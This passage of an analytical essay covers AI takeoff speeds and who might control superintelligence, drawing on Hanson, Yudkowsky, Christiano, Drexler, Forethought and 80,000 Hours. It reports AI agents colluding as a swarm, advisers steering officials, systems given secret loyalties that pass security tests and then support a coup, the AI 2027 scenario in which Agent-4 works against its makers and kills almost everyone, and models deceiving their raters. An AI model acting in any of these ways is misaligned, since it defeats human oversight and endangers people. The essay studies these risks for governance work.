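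The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, in a demonstration that also included hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before most people, and his team used its own inventions. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

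Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop included the human brain, which never improved, while the loop of a machine that redesigns itself has no such fixed part. He therefore thinks the most important factor is how quickly a competitor's output adds to its own abilities, and that this explains why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. This is a good reason to treat Engelbart as weak evidence about self-improving machines. But such a machine might still need thousands of small insights, and one team would struggle to supply them.

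### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Near the end of the debate, Hanson reduced the disagreement to how AI systems improve. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small, separable parts. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards and sell content to one another, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A project would need a rapid series of deep insights into architecture to pull away from the others. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

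Muehlhauser quotes a list from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson extends the point about overall design from his own nine years in AI to the field's first 60 years. Hanson adds that new proposals for architectures had become rarer and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. He compares brains to cities and economies, where many capable details matter more than the general plan. He also says humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which might require only a small change in the brain.

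Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds AI research, published notes of a 2016 conversation with Hanson that explain the reasoning behind this view. He argues that the more modules a mind has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. If a task passes through a hundred modules that each take the same time, doubling the speed of one cuts the total time by only 0.5 per cent. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his suspicion that academic subjects mislead people because teachers simplify them to a few essential principles. He expects intelligence to advance as organisms and industries do, through many small improvements.

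Yudkowsky objected that AI programs in 2008 did not trade content. A programmer could buy example data, but each new system had to form its own concepts from it. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time would store what they learned in different forms, even if they ran the same code. An improvement to one system's code might not fit another system either. Machines clever enough to translate improvements for one another could already do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then. He also doubted that narrow specialists would come first. A machine that could do biology research would probably need to be able to learn other jobs, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers.

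The AI developed since then fits neither account neatly. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers have improved them largely with more data, more computing and many refinements. That supports Hanson's account. But a single model can translate, write software and answer questions about biology, as Yudkowsky expected, and companies produce such models in enormous training runs instead of assembling them from bought parts. Followers can still copy much of what a model has learned. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that store its learning, followers can download them. They can also train a new model on its answers. Both methods make catching up easier than Yudkowsky's remarks about the apple suggest.

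### Out-innovating the rest of the world

Hanson's main objection to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was that Bostrom seemed to assume a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could soon innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson read a few dozen reviews of the book and found only two that mentioned this objection. Bostrom's chart of a takeoff shows the abilities of an ordinary person with modern tools, and those of humanity as a whole, as flat lines that the machine's rising ability crosses. Hanson pointed out that the lines would stay flat only if the project shared nothing and everyone else's tools hardly improved in the meantime.

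Better software makes it easier to write more software, but it does so for anyone who has it. A project pulls ahead only if this feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside. It could try to ensure this by refusing to sell its discoveries, but it would then lose the income that pays for its growth.

Hanson compares the idea of a lone project to someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have mistakenly imagined a blacksmith building an industry by himself and threatening the town with it. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. If intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, no inventor can improve all of it in one place.

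Hanson raised this objection before the debate, in *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list discussion from 2006. He observed that a person shares ideas inside his own head far more easily than with other people. Yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because any one person discovers so little. An AI with a modest advantage in internal communication would therefore still depend on the wider economy, and it would need an enormous advantage to do without it.

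Yudkowsky thinks the advantage would be enormous. Neurons work at no more than about a hundred cycles a second, so a machine running at computer speeds would gain little by waiting for human help. He asked whether computer chips would have improved on the same timetable if their designers had been running on the latest chips. He complained that Hanson imagines a future of cheap, human-like workers but never makes them faster or cleverer. Hanson distrusted the mathematics of explosive growth because anyone can produce a curve that goes to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Economies usually contain dozens of such factors, and they still grow exponentially, with rare jumps.

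The argument resumed in 2016, when Yudkowsky cited AI's success at the board game Go as evidence for his side, because a small team had made a sudden gain with a new program. Hanson replied that firms often make sudden gains in a single product, whereas nations grow steadily because their output combines the work of many firms. He argued that an AI able to do most of the jobs in an economy would need the breadth of a nation. He said he would take seriously a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI work produced unusually large and general gains. Today's general models weaken his comparison with single products, since one training run can improve performance at many jobs.

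Hanson's forecasts of when and how AI would arrive have also held up poorly. In 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and he expected emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers, to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. This is some reason to distrust his sense of how AI progresses, but his question about out-innovating the world would be just as hard to answer if the machine arrived next year.

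### What happened to those who came second

Hanson counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. He compares how far the first to benefit from such changes got ahead of everyone else. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated all other life on Earth. The gaps were much smaller when farming and industry spread, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily between people than between species.

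He listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins help a competitor to win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. It narrows if competitors buy from one another, copy one another or use the same standards. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others. For example, one AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Its rivals could not then use those computers, whereas a design can have many users at once.

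No single farmer or factory owner took over the world, but Hanson himself says that farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. Many builders might therefore share superintelligence while everyone else loses.

### Weaker machines come first

Katja Grace reached a similar view after attending a conference of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. A project could overtake the rest of the world through one big jump, or by growing slightly faster than everyone else for a long time. She thinks the second route also requires a jump, because the project would need a cause of faster growth that nobody else had anything close to. Human-level AI would certainly be a jump if somebody invented it tomorrow, which Grace takes as evidence that nobody will. If a project reaches it by small steps, others will probably be close behind.

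The same applies to self-improvement. Before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself indefinitely, people will probably build AIs that improve themselves a little and then stop. These weaker systems will have sped up the whole field by the time the strong one appears, so its maker will have fast-moving rivals. Secrecy would help the maker less than it might seem. Grace suggests that if the inventor of writing had kept it secret, he could have read only his own notes, while people who shared a writing system accumulated everyone's.

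She allows one large exception, which is that an AI that took only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world combined could probably stop other research, however close its competitors had been. She had seen no good evidence that this would happen so fast. Yudkowsky's account of thresholds gives a reason to expect it. He says that asking a weak AI to improve itself is like asking a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. A series of slightly better machines might therefore achieve almost nothing until one of them crossed the threshold, and the earlier machines would not have sped up the field's research.

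On this point Grace's prediction has done better so far. The economist Kaushik Basu writes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026) that AI models can already build more advanced AI with little human involvement. Even if that exaggerates what they can do unaided, AI has become useful for building AI before it can do so without people, though a threshold could still lie ahead.

Paul Christiano took up the gradualist case in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* and proposed a test for it. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate today. In a fast takeoff, growth would go more or less straight from its ordinary rate to 100 per cent a year.

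Christiano expects a slow takeoff because somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a new technology slightly earlier. If a system that doubles the economy in a year is possible, a weaker one that doubles it in four years should be profitable first, and many people will be trying to build it. So by the time superintelligence appears, the leader's competitors will have powerful AI of their own, and the economy will already be growing very fast. A 12-month lead might still bring a decisive strategic advantage, but Christiano thinks getting such a lead then would be about as hard as inventing aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else.

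A lead gives a project less advantage when growth is slow. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, six months apart. If output doubles every four years, the leader produces 9 per cent more than the follower. It produces 41 per cent more if output doubles every year, and 64 times as much if output doubles every month. A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to buy, copy or steal what the leader has.

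But the definition measures total output regardless of who produces it, so one company could, in principle, produce the entire four-year doubling. Christiano's conclusion also requires the technology to spread during those years, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, can argue that a slow takeoff might still have one winner.

### Superintelligence without a single machine

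Hanson, Grace and Christiano all ask how many projects will have powerful AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be something a project could have. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described it as a collection of services. Each service uses limited time and resources to complete a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a component.

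AI research consists of such tasks too. People gather data, propose designs, train systems and test them, and a separate service could automate each step. Better services would then help produce still better ones, so progress would accelerate without any machine rewriting itself. Once the services could also develop new services, together they could match or exceed human ability at any task somebody wanted done. People would still choose the tasks. Nobody would have built a single agent with plans of its own, so there would be no machine to obey its maker or escape.

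Customers, though, seem to want agents, because an AI that can pursue a goal for days saves them the time and attention of managing a long chain of services. A more recent version of Drexler's idea allows for agents. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, Jang describes a paper in which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that human-level AI may arrive as a "patchwork". The most capable models are expensive and do more than most jobs require, so companies have a reason to build cheaper, specialised agents and coordinate them. General intelligence might then belong to the network instead of to any agent in it.

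Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who work with a research team at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that the picture of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the system still worked.

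Evans and his co-workers report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce what amount to debates among several points of view. They found that strengthening this conversational pattern improved accuracy on hard problems, and that the pattern appears even when developers reward a model only for correct answers. The researchers expect an intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with perhaps trillions of agents. Its safety would depend on institutions in which different AIs have different jobs and check one another. An AI at a labour department might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI might examine the government's AI.

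This argument is more about how minds work than about who owns them. All the voices in DeepSeek-R1's debates belong to a model that one company trained. A large organisation can contain many minds and still act as one power, as Evans and colleagues themselves say of corporations and states. Even a society of a trillion agents could be a singleton if it had a single authority at the top. Drexler's model has the same problem, since one company could own all the services.

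### Whether many AIs would be safer

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, thinks many builders should share control, whether or not that would happen without encouragement. *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a Singleton world, where people rely on one supremely powerful AI and the good character of its makers, with a Plural world, where almost everyone has access to capable AI. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore thinks those who favour a singleton should have to prove their case.

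In a November interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) traces his distrust of central control partly to his family's stories of life under the dictatorship in Egypt, where he was born. He classes AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that printing could spread great evils and that the Church must control it, and Naam thinks the Pope had good reason to fear for the Church. Naam, who spent 13 years at Microsoft, sees little in language models that would lock customers in as an operating system does. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models reduces the danger of monopoly, and that models anyone can download reduce it further.

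Naam's case for safety depends on defenders having the same tools as attackers. He expects software to favour the defence in the long run, because people can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He admits that attackers adapt faster and that intrusions will probably get worse first. He adds that many current attacks use closed commercial models with bypassed safeguards, so restricting open models would not prevent them. This argument is reasonable for software but much weaker for biology, because eight billion human bodies can't be updated like software. A reader who replied to his essay made the point by imagining a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

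The science writer Matt Ridley expresses the same hope in biological terms in a speech reported in the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*. He expects an ecosystem of AI species that hold one another in check, as viruses and sharks do. But humans came to dominate most other species. A balance among AIs might also do little to protect people, just as a balance among predators does little to protect their prey.

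Having many builders may make each less careful. Basu explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Companies that fear one another may skip precautions, and so may the United States and China. But Basu sees a danger in monopoly too. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and restraint took hold after the Soviet Union built its own. That is a single case, from the end of a world war, and there were few enough nuclear powers for their governments to negotiate, whereas Naam's world would have vastly more participants.

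A world with many builders would also have to prevent its AIs from joining forces against humans. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with AIs as a group. He argued that AIs with no built-in concern for humans could easily agree to cut such slow and defenceless creatures out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. He would also require developers to show that they could pay for any harm their creations did, perhaps through insurance. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson later put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1 per cent.

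Hanson's answer is strongest while AIs still depend on institutions that include people. AIs might eventually set up their own institutions, as human merchants once left the customs of older communities behind. Drexler thought people could prevent collusion by using systems with different designs, training and goals, and by limiting communication between them. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, shows that limiting communication is difficult. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work independently found ways to communicate and, as Basu puts it, began to act as a swarm. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is weaker evidence that AIs from competing builders would cooperate.

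Naam proposes that developers use their AIs to check one another's. He says he would reconsider his preference for plural AI if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition leaves out the danger Yudkowsky described to Hanson, in which the whole population of AIs is a threat even though no single model is. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Plurality and 6pack care* expects roughly this, predicting that groups of moderately capable agents would almost inevitably develop into systems that either take power from people directly or steer their decisions. This could happen without a plot, through what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

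Even a victorious AI might not remain one power for long. The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that a world ruler with no outside enemy would break into factions, because its parts would have different jobs and so different interests. Its data centres on two coasts, for example, might fight each other. The essay also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but governments have lasted for centuries without any proof of their own stability. It predicts that rival forms of machine life will compete under the law of the jungle, in a future that may be "incompatible with natural humanity".

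## The case that companies, their leaders and governments will contest control

Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how many projects will have powerful AI, but both usually treat a project as one competitor with one aim. Real projects have a chief executive, a board, investors and staff, and they operate in countries with courts, police and armies. Other writers therefore doubt the fourth assumption of the usual story, that the project acts as a single agent. They expect a struggle over superintelligence inside the leading project, and between that project and its government.

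### One human or many, one machine or many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation to AI by the number of humans and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one human directs one system. In single/multi, one human directs several systems; in multi/single, several humans direct one system; and in multi/multi, several humans direct several systems. The usual account of the singularity describes single/single delegation, even when the "single" human is a team like Tegmark's Omegas.

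Critch and Krueger discuss 29 lines of research, of which 12 concern the single/single case and four concern the multi/multi case. They question whether solving the single/single case would be enough. One arrangement could turn into another without anyone planning it.

Suppose a founder owns an obedient machine and runs a hundred copies of it, including one to manage the company's money and one to guard its computers. If the security copy tries to cut off a supplier that the finance copy depends on, she has to choose between them or let another copy choose. Even if every copy follows its instructions perfectly, their combined actions may produce a result she never wanted.

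The machine's value also attracts people who want a say in what it does. Investors pay for the computers and expect seats on the board, the army wants the machine for its own purposes, and a regulator wants the power to switch it off. Once the founder can't refuse them all, several people direct one system. If the board votes to sell it to the army and the founder orders it to ignore the vote, the machine cannot obey both. If she sells copies, or a thief steals one, many owners will have machines that work against one another.

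Somebody has to decide in advance whose orders an advanced AI will follow. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how this might work for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI is AI that is roughly as capable as humans at most tasks. Forethought expects the developers to write a constitution for the system. The obvious choice would be to give the project's governing board the final say on unclear cases and on changes to the constitution. The board would then control the AGI and any successors the AGI designed, even if no board member had written any of the code.

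Critch and Krueger's research list for the multi/single case, in which several parties delegate to one AI system, includes "shareable execution control", technical means for the parties to decide jointly whether the system may run. It would work like a bank vault that needs two keys, but it would protect the key-holders from one another only if none of them could get a copy of the system without the lock.

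### Leaders who no longer need followers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to remove Gorbachev from power, but their attempt collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

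By this argument, a leader with an AI workforce doesn't need partners. That weakens one of the restraints on Bostrom's list, conspirators' fear that their partners will exclude them next.

A leader could openly make that workforce loyal to himself. The law might require armed robots to serve the constitution, but a powerful head of state could press for them to put his commands first. Armies would probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, though fear of falling behind a rival could make them hurry. Even without robot soldiers, a ruler might be able to use loyal AI in the civil service to expand surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and to identify political opponents, until he was strong enough to set the constitution aside. Strikes would be much less effective because machines could do the strikers' work, and he could eventually replace even the people who had helped him into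 power.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors without any other human knowing. The company might then sell the systems to the army, where they would pass every security test and carry out a coup after deployment. Since a whole AI workforce can descend from a few systems, the chief executive would need to corrupt only those few.

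The plotter would need remarkable skill at alignment to give a machine a goal, hide it from testers and keep it intact through several rounds of redesign. Yudkowsky considers that last step one of the hardest problems in the field, even for people working in the open. A chief executive who got it wrong might end up with a machine that deceived him as well as everyone else.

In the remaining mechanism, a few executives or officials keep the best system to themselves. AI companies already use some models that they have not released. If those models became far more capable than the public ones, people with access could plan, persuade and hack at a level nobody outside could match, and gradually become powerful enough for a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that someone with a strong enough advantage in hacking could take over many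 military AI systems at once without having built any of them.

None of these mechanisms has a precedent, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. As long as human soldiers hold most of a country's weapons, they can refuse to take part. But 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country, because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene. So an army that had automated only a few of its units might be vulnerable.

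### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

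The suppliers have to be independent. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's drones, and a plotter has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting any given supplier. If the suppliers develop their software separately, the plotter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting all three. If they all build on the same underlying model, the chance may be close to one in ten, so buying from three companies could give the army little more protection than buying from one.

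Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A parliament will struggle to question a president whose AI model is a year newer than its own.

The people these measures restrain often have the authority to remove them. 80,000 Hours concedes this but sees a reason for hope. Most powerful people would lose if a rival took complete control, so most have an interest in keeping the safeguards.

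### Gaining control without a coup

A company might also gain control of the government body set up to oversee it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional American company, Apex AI, whose system learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, including some in China, follow within months. The American government responds by placing all the country's AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

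By 2032, AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and Paradox AI control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States if he blocks it, and he quietly drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it is in the national interest, because most of those advisers are older Apex or Paradox models. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft and evaluate most of its proposals.

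In this story, Apex has only a third of the votes, so the other members can formally outvote it. Its power comes from building the machines they use to learn what they are voting on. Apex wins control from the government without becoming the legal authority, and elections continue throughout.

The scenario only works if nobody has access to an independent system good enough to notice what Apex's models are doing. That is plausible if two companies supply everyone, but much less plausible if ten do. 80,000 Hours itself lists developments that might spread power instead. For example, the intelligence explosion might never come or might soon fade, and competition might keep giving the public better models. AI could also make it easier to find out what voters want and what governments are doing.

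In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worries about a future in which the public is content while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe. She imagines American elections going to whichever candidate promises the most generous material benefits, with voters accepting the arrangement because they are getting richer. Governments now have a practical reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid nearly all the tax, although voters could still remove a government that ignored them.

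### An estimate of rule by fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay that also ran in Forethought's newsletter, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance of both should put the chance of this outcome at about 14 per cent (0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14), plus whatever chance they see of a small group ruling by other means.

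More than half of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus considers them less likely mainly because the company's own government can watch the company's power grow and has the force to intervene.

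The numbers come partly from direct guesses about each route and partly from a simple model that takes more detailed guesses as inputs. Splitting a large guess into smaller ones can reveal inconsistencies, but it adds no new evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges for the results. The ranking of the routes is more informative than the percentages. It depends on the assumption that governments will notice a dangerous company in time and act. That assumption would fail if the takeoff were very fast or if officials depended on the company's own systems for information, as they do in the Apex story.

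The estimate is hard to compare with independent work because few people study the problem. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups. Forethought published both the coup report and the note on world government, and Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, is a researcher there. When several of these publications describe a company as less dangerous than a head of state, their agreement may reflect a single shared judgement.

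The estimate is still useful for testing the usual story because it assumes that the machine obeys. Even on that assumption, it puts the chance that one or a few company heads alone take control at only about one in twelve. The autocratic route also partly fits the story. If a dictator's state builds the first superintelligence and he directs it, there is one maker and one controller, although the maker is a government.

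The 25-person limit also leaves out larger groups that could still exclude almost everyone, such as a ruling party with a thousand senior members. *The value of moral diversity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes outcomes ranging from a coup by insiders in a laboratory or government to the dominance of one country, whose citizens or rulers would then hold the political power. A world run by the American electorate would be a failure for a Brazilian, but the 23 per cent would not include it.

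Seizures of power by humans are also hard to separate from seizures by AI. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, reports the complaint that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which was in charge. A president might believe he was using his AI advisers to defeat his opponents while the advisers were using him. nonplus excludes such cases by assuming that alignment works.

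### A government project

If governments can stop a company that becomes too powerful, they can also take it over. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not protect its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that officials would not leave the technology to private companies once they understood its military importance. The companies might keep their names and shareholders but work for the government, much as the makers of fighter aircraft do. He welcomed this because he trusted constitutional checks, which had restrained power for two centuries, more than a chief executive's good intentions.

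The Manhattan Project shows what such a change could mean for the people who build the technology. Szilárd, who had helped bring the idea of an atomic bomb to Roosevelt's attention, organised a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan unless detailed terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. About 70 of the project's scientists signed. The petition never reached President Truman, and the United States dropped the bomb three weeks later.

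In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, with a Chinese project a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and an employee leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings at that point.

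In one ending, the committee fears losing to China and lets Agent-4 continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, the company and the government come to trust the successor, and in 2030 the machines kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and replaces Agent-4 with a system whose reasoning people can read. The committee's members are the humans who stay in charge. They make the AI answer to the committee as a whole because they fear that one of them might otherwise give it secret loyalties.

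OpenBrain builds the first superintelligence in both endings but doesn't control it alone in either. In the better ending, a small committee has authority over the most powerful technology in history, and most of the public had no part in choosing its members. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show that events would go this way, but it does show that avoiding a takeover by AI is a separate problem from avoiding a takeover by a small group, because the committee prevents an AI takeover and still holds control itself.

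### Who could overrule the project

Forethought argues that if there is a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without intending to. The project would soon have superintelligence, and unless others acted quickly, it could stop them from getting their own. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

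How likely a project is to reach this position depends on who can stop it. A private company is the least likely, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A national government has no higher authority at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they received a copy of the system. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop, because it could include every country in the chip supply chain and would have fewer outside enemies.

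Forethought nevertheless prefers a government project to a private one, because corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, while democracies, despite their faults, have some experience of doing so. It argues that a private AGI would by default serve the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once in control of the AGI. Even if the board prevailed, authority over the world would belong to the company's largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to intervene in any case, and thinks a takeover in the middle of a crisis would be hasty and would leave out other countries.

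A reader who doubts that the government will intervene could draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises. A private project is subject to a government with courts and police, whereas a state project puts the police and the superintelligence in one organisation. Nationalising the leading company would reduce the 8 per cent that the November estimate gives to routes led only by company heads, but it could easily add more than that to routes through a head of government.

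The outcome would depend on whether the constitution that Aschenbrenner trusts could still work inside a secret project. Courts and legislatures can restrain a programme only if they know what it does. Truman had been vice president for almost three months when Roosevelt died, and he learned the details of the atomic bomb only after becoming president. The secrecy that protects a model from foreign spies would also hide it from most of the people who are supposed to supervise it. A government project would need judges and legislators with full access and their own technical staff, but every additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

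Companies and governments have begun to disagree about these matters. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War "a warning shot".

### Control by several democracies

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants no company or government to have sole control. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he might give it to "the right combination of governments". He worried that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He then hesitated about handing it over and spoke of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

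The newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the exchange, finds the answer inadequate. Amodei has also written that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027, so the machine might arrive before the governments agree on how to govern it. He has suggested that representative institutions might contribute to the constitution Anthropic writes for its AI, Claude, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on that constitution, and the company alone decided what to do with their answers. The newsletter's main objection is that nobody has asked the public whether to build such machines.

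This last objection goes beyond control, since even a perfectly democratic world council could oversee something most people never wanted. The objection about timing is harder for Amodei to answer. If joint governance takes longer to arrange than superintelligence takes to build, his preference in practice means control by a company, or by whichever government takes over the company first. Joint governance would also leave a company in charge of the daily work, so inspectors from several governments would have to detect a secret loyalty in a system that its makers understood better than the inspectors did.

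Forethought proposes that several governments run the project themselves, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. It would admit only democracies, partly because it thinks the United States would never give up enough power for a project that included every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

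Forethought adds that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it only by about ten. This argument works if the aim is a wide range of values among those in power. It will not persuade the billions of people outside the coalition, who would have no vote under either a dictator or the democracies.

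The voting rules would also have to keep working as the technology advances. If each citizen of the member countries had one vote, a country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore proposes fixed shares that roughly reflect population at the start. It admits that these shares could become very unfair later, which is one reason to make the whole arrangement temporary and renegotiate it after a set number of years.

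Countries outside the coalition would have reasons to resist long before then, including by stealing the model or attacking the project. Forethought suggests promising them a large share of the benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, though its proposal would give authoritarian governments little formal power. Such guarantees are hard to make credible, because a coalition powerful enough that other countries need guarantees from it could also break them.

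Its model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the United States more than half the votes, and its permanent rules came into force in 1973. If the leading AI project followed the same timetable and needed only two years to get from AGI to superintelligence, it would still be under interim rules when it got there.

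## The case that no human will control it

A president, a chief executive and a council of democracies would use superintelligence for different purposes, but all would need it to follow their orders. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think it would not obey anyone. Other researchers think people could lose control of their own societies even if every AI system followed its instructions. In November 2026, people also began arguing publicly about whether some developers intend to give control away.

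### Goals that nobody chose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that they think OpenAI and its competitors are trying to build one now.

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. Developers start with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a program that repeatedly changes them slightly so that the language model's answers score better. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. The book describes modern AI as "grown" and not "crafted", as quoted by Prometheus Root, a website that summarises it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" (quoted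 in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. If developers reward a model whenever human raters approve of its answers, the model might acquire the goal of helping people, of winning approval, or of producing some feature of the text that usually goes with approval. All three goals would earn the same score, so the developers couldn't tell from the score which one the model had. They would find out only later, when the model was able to deceive the raters or do without them.

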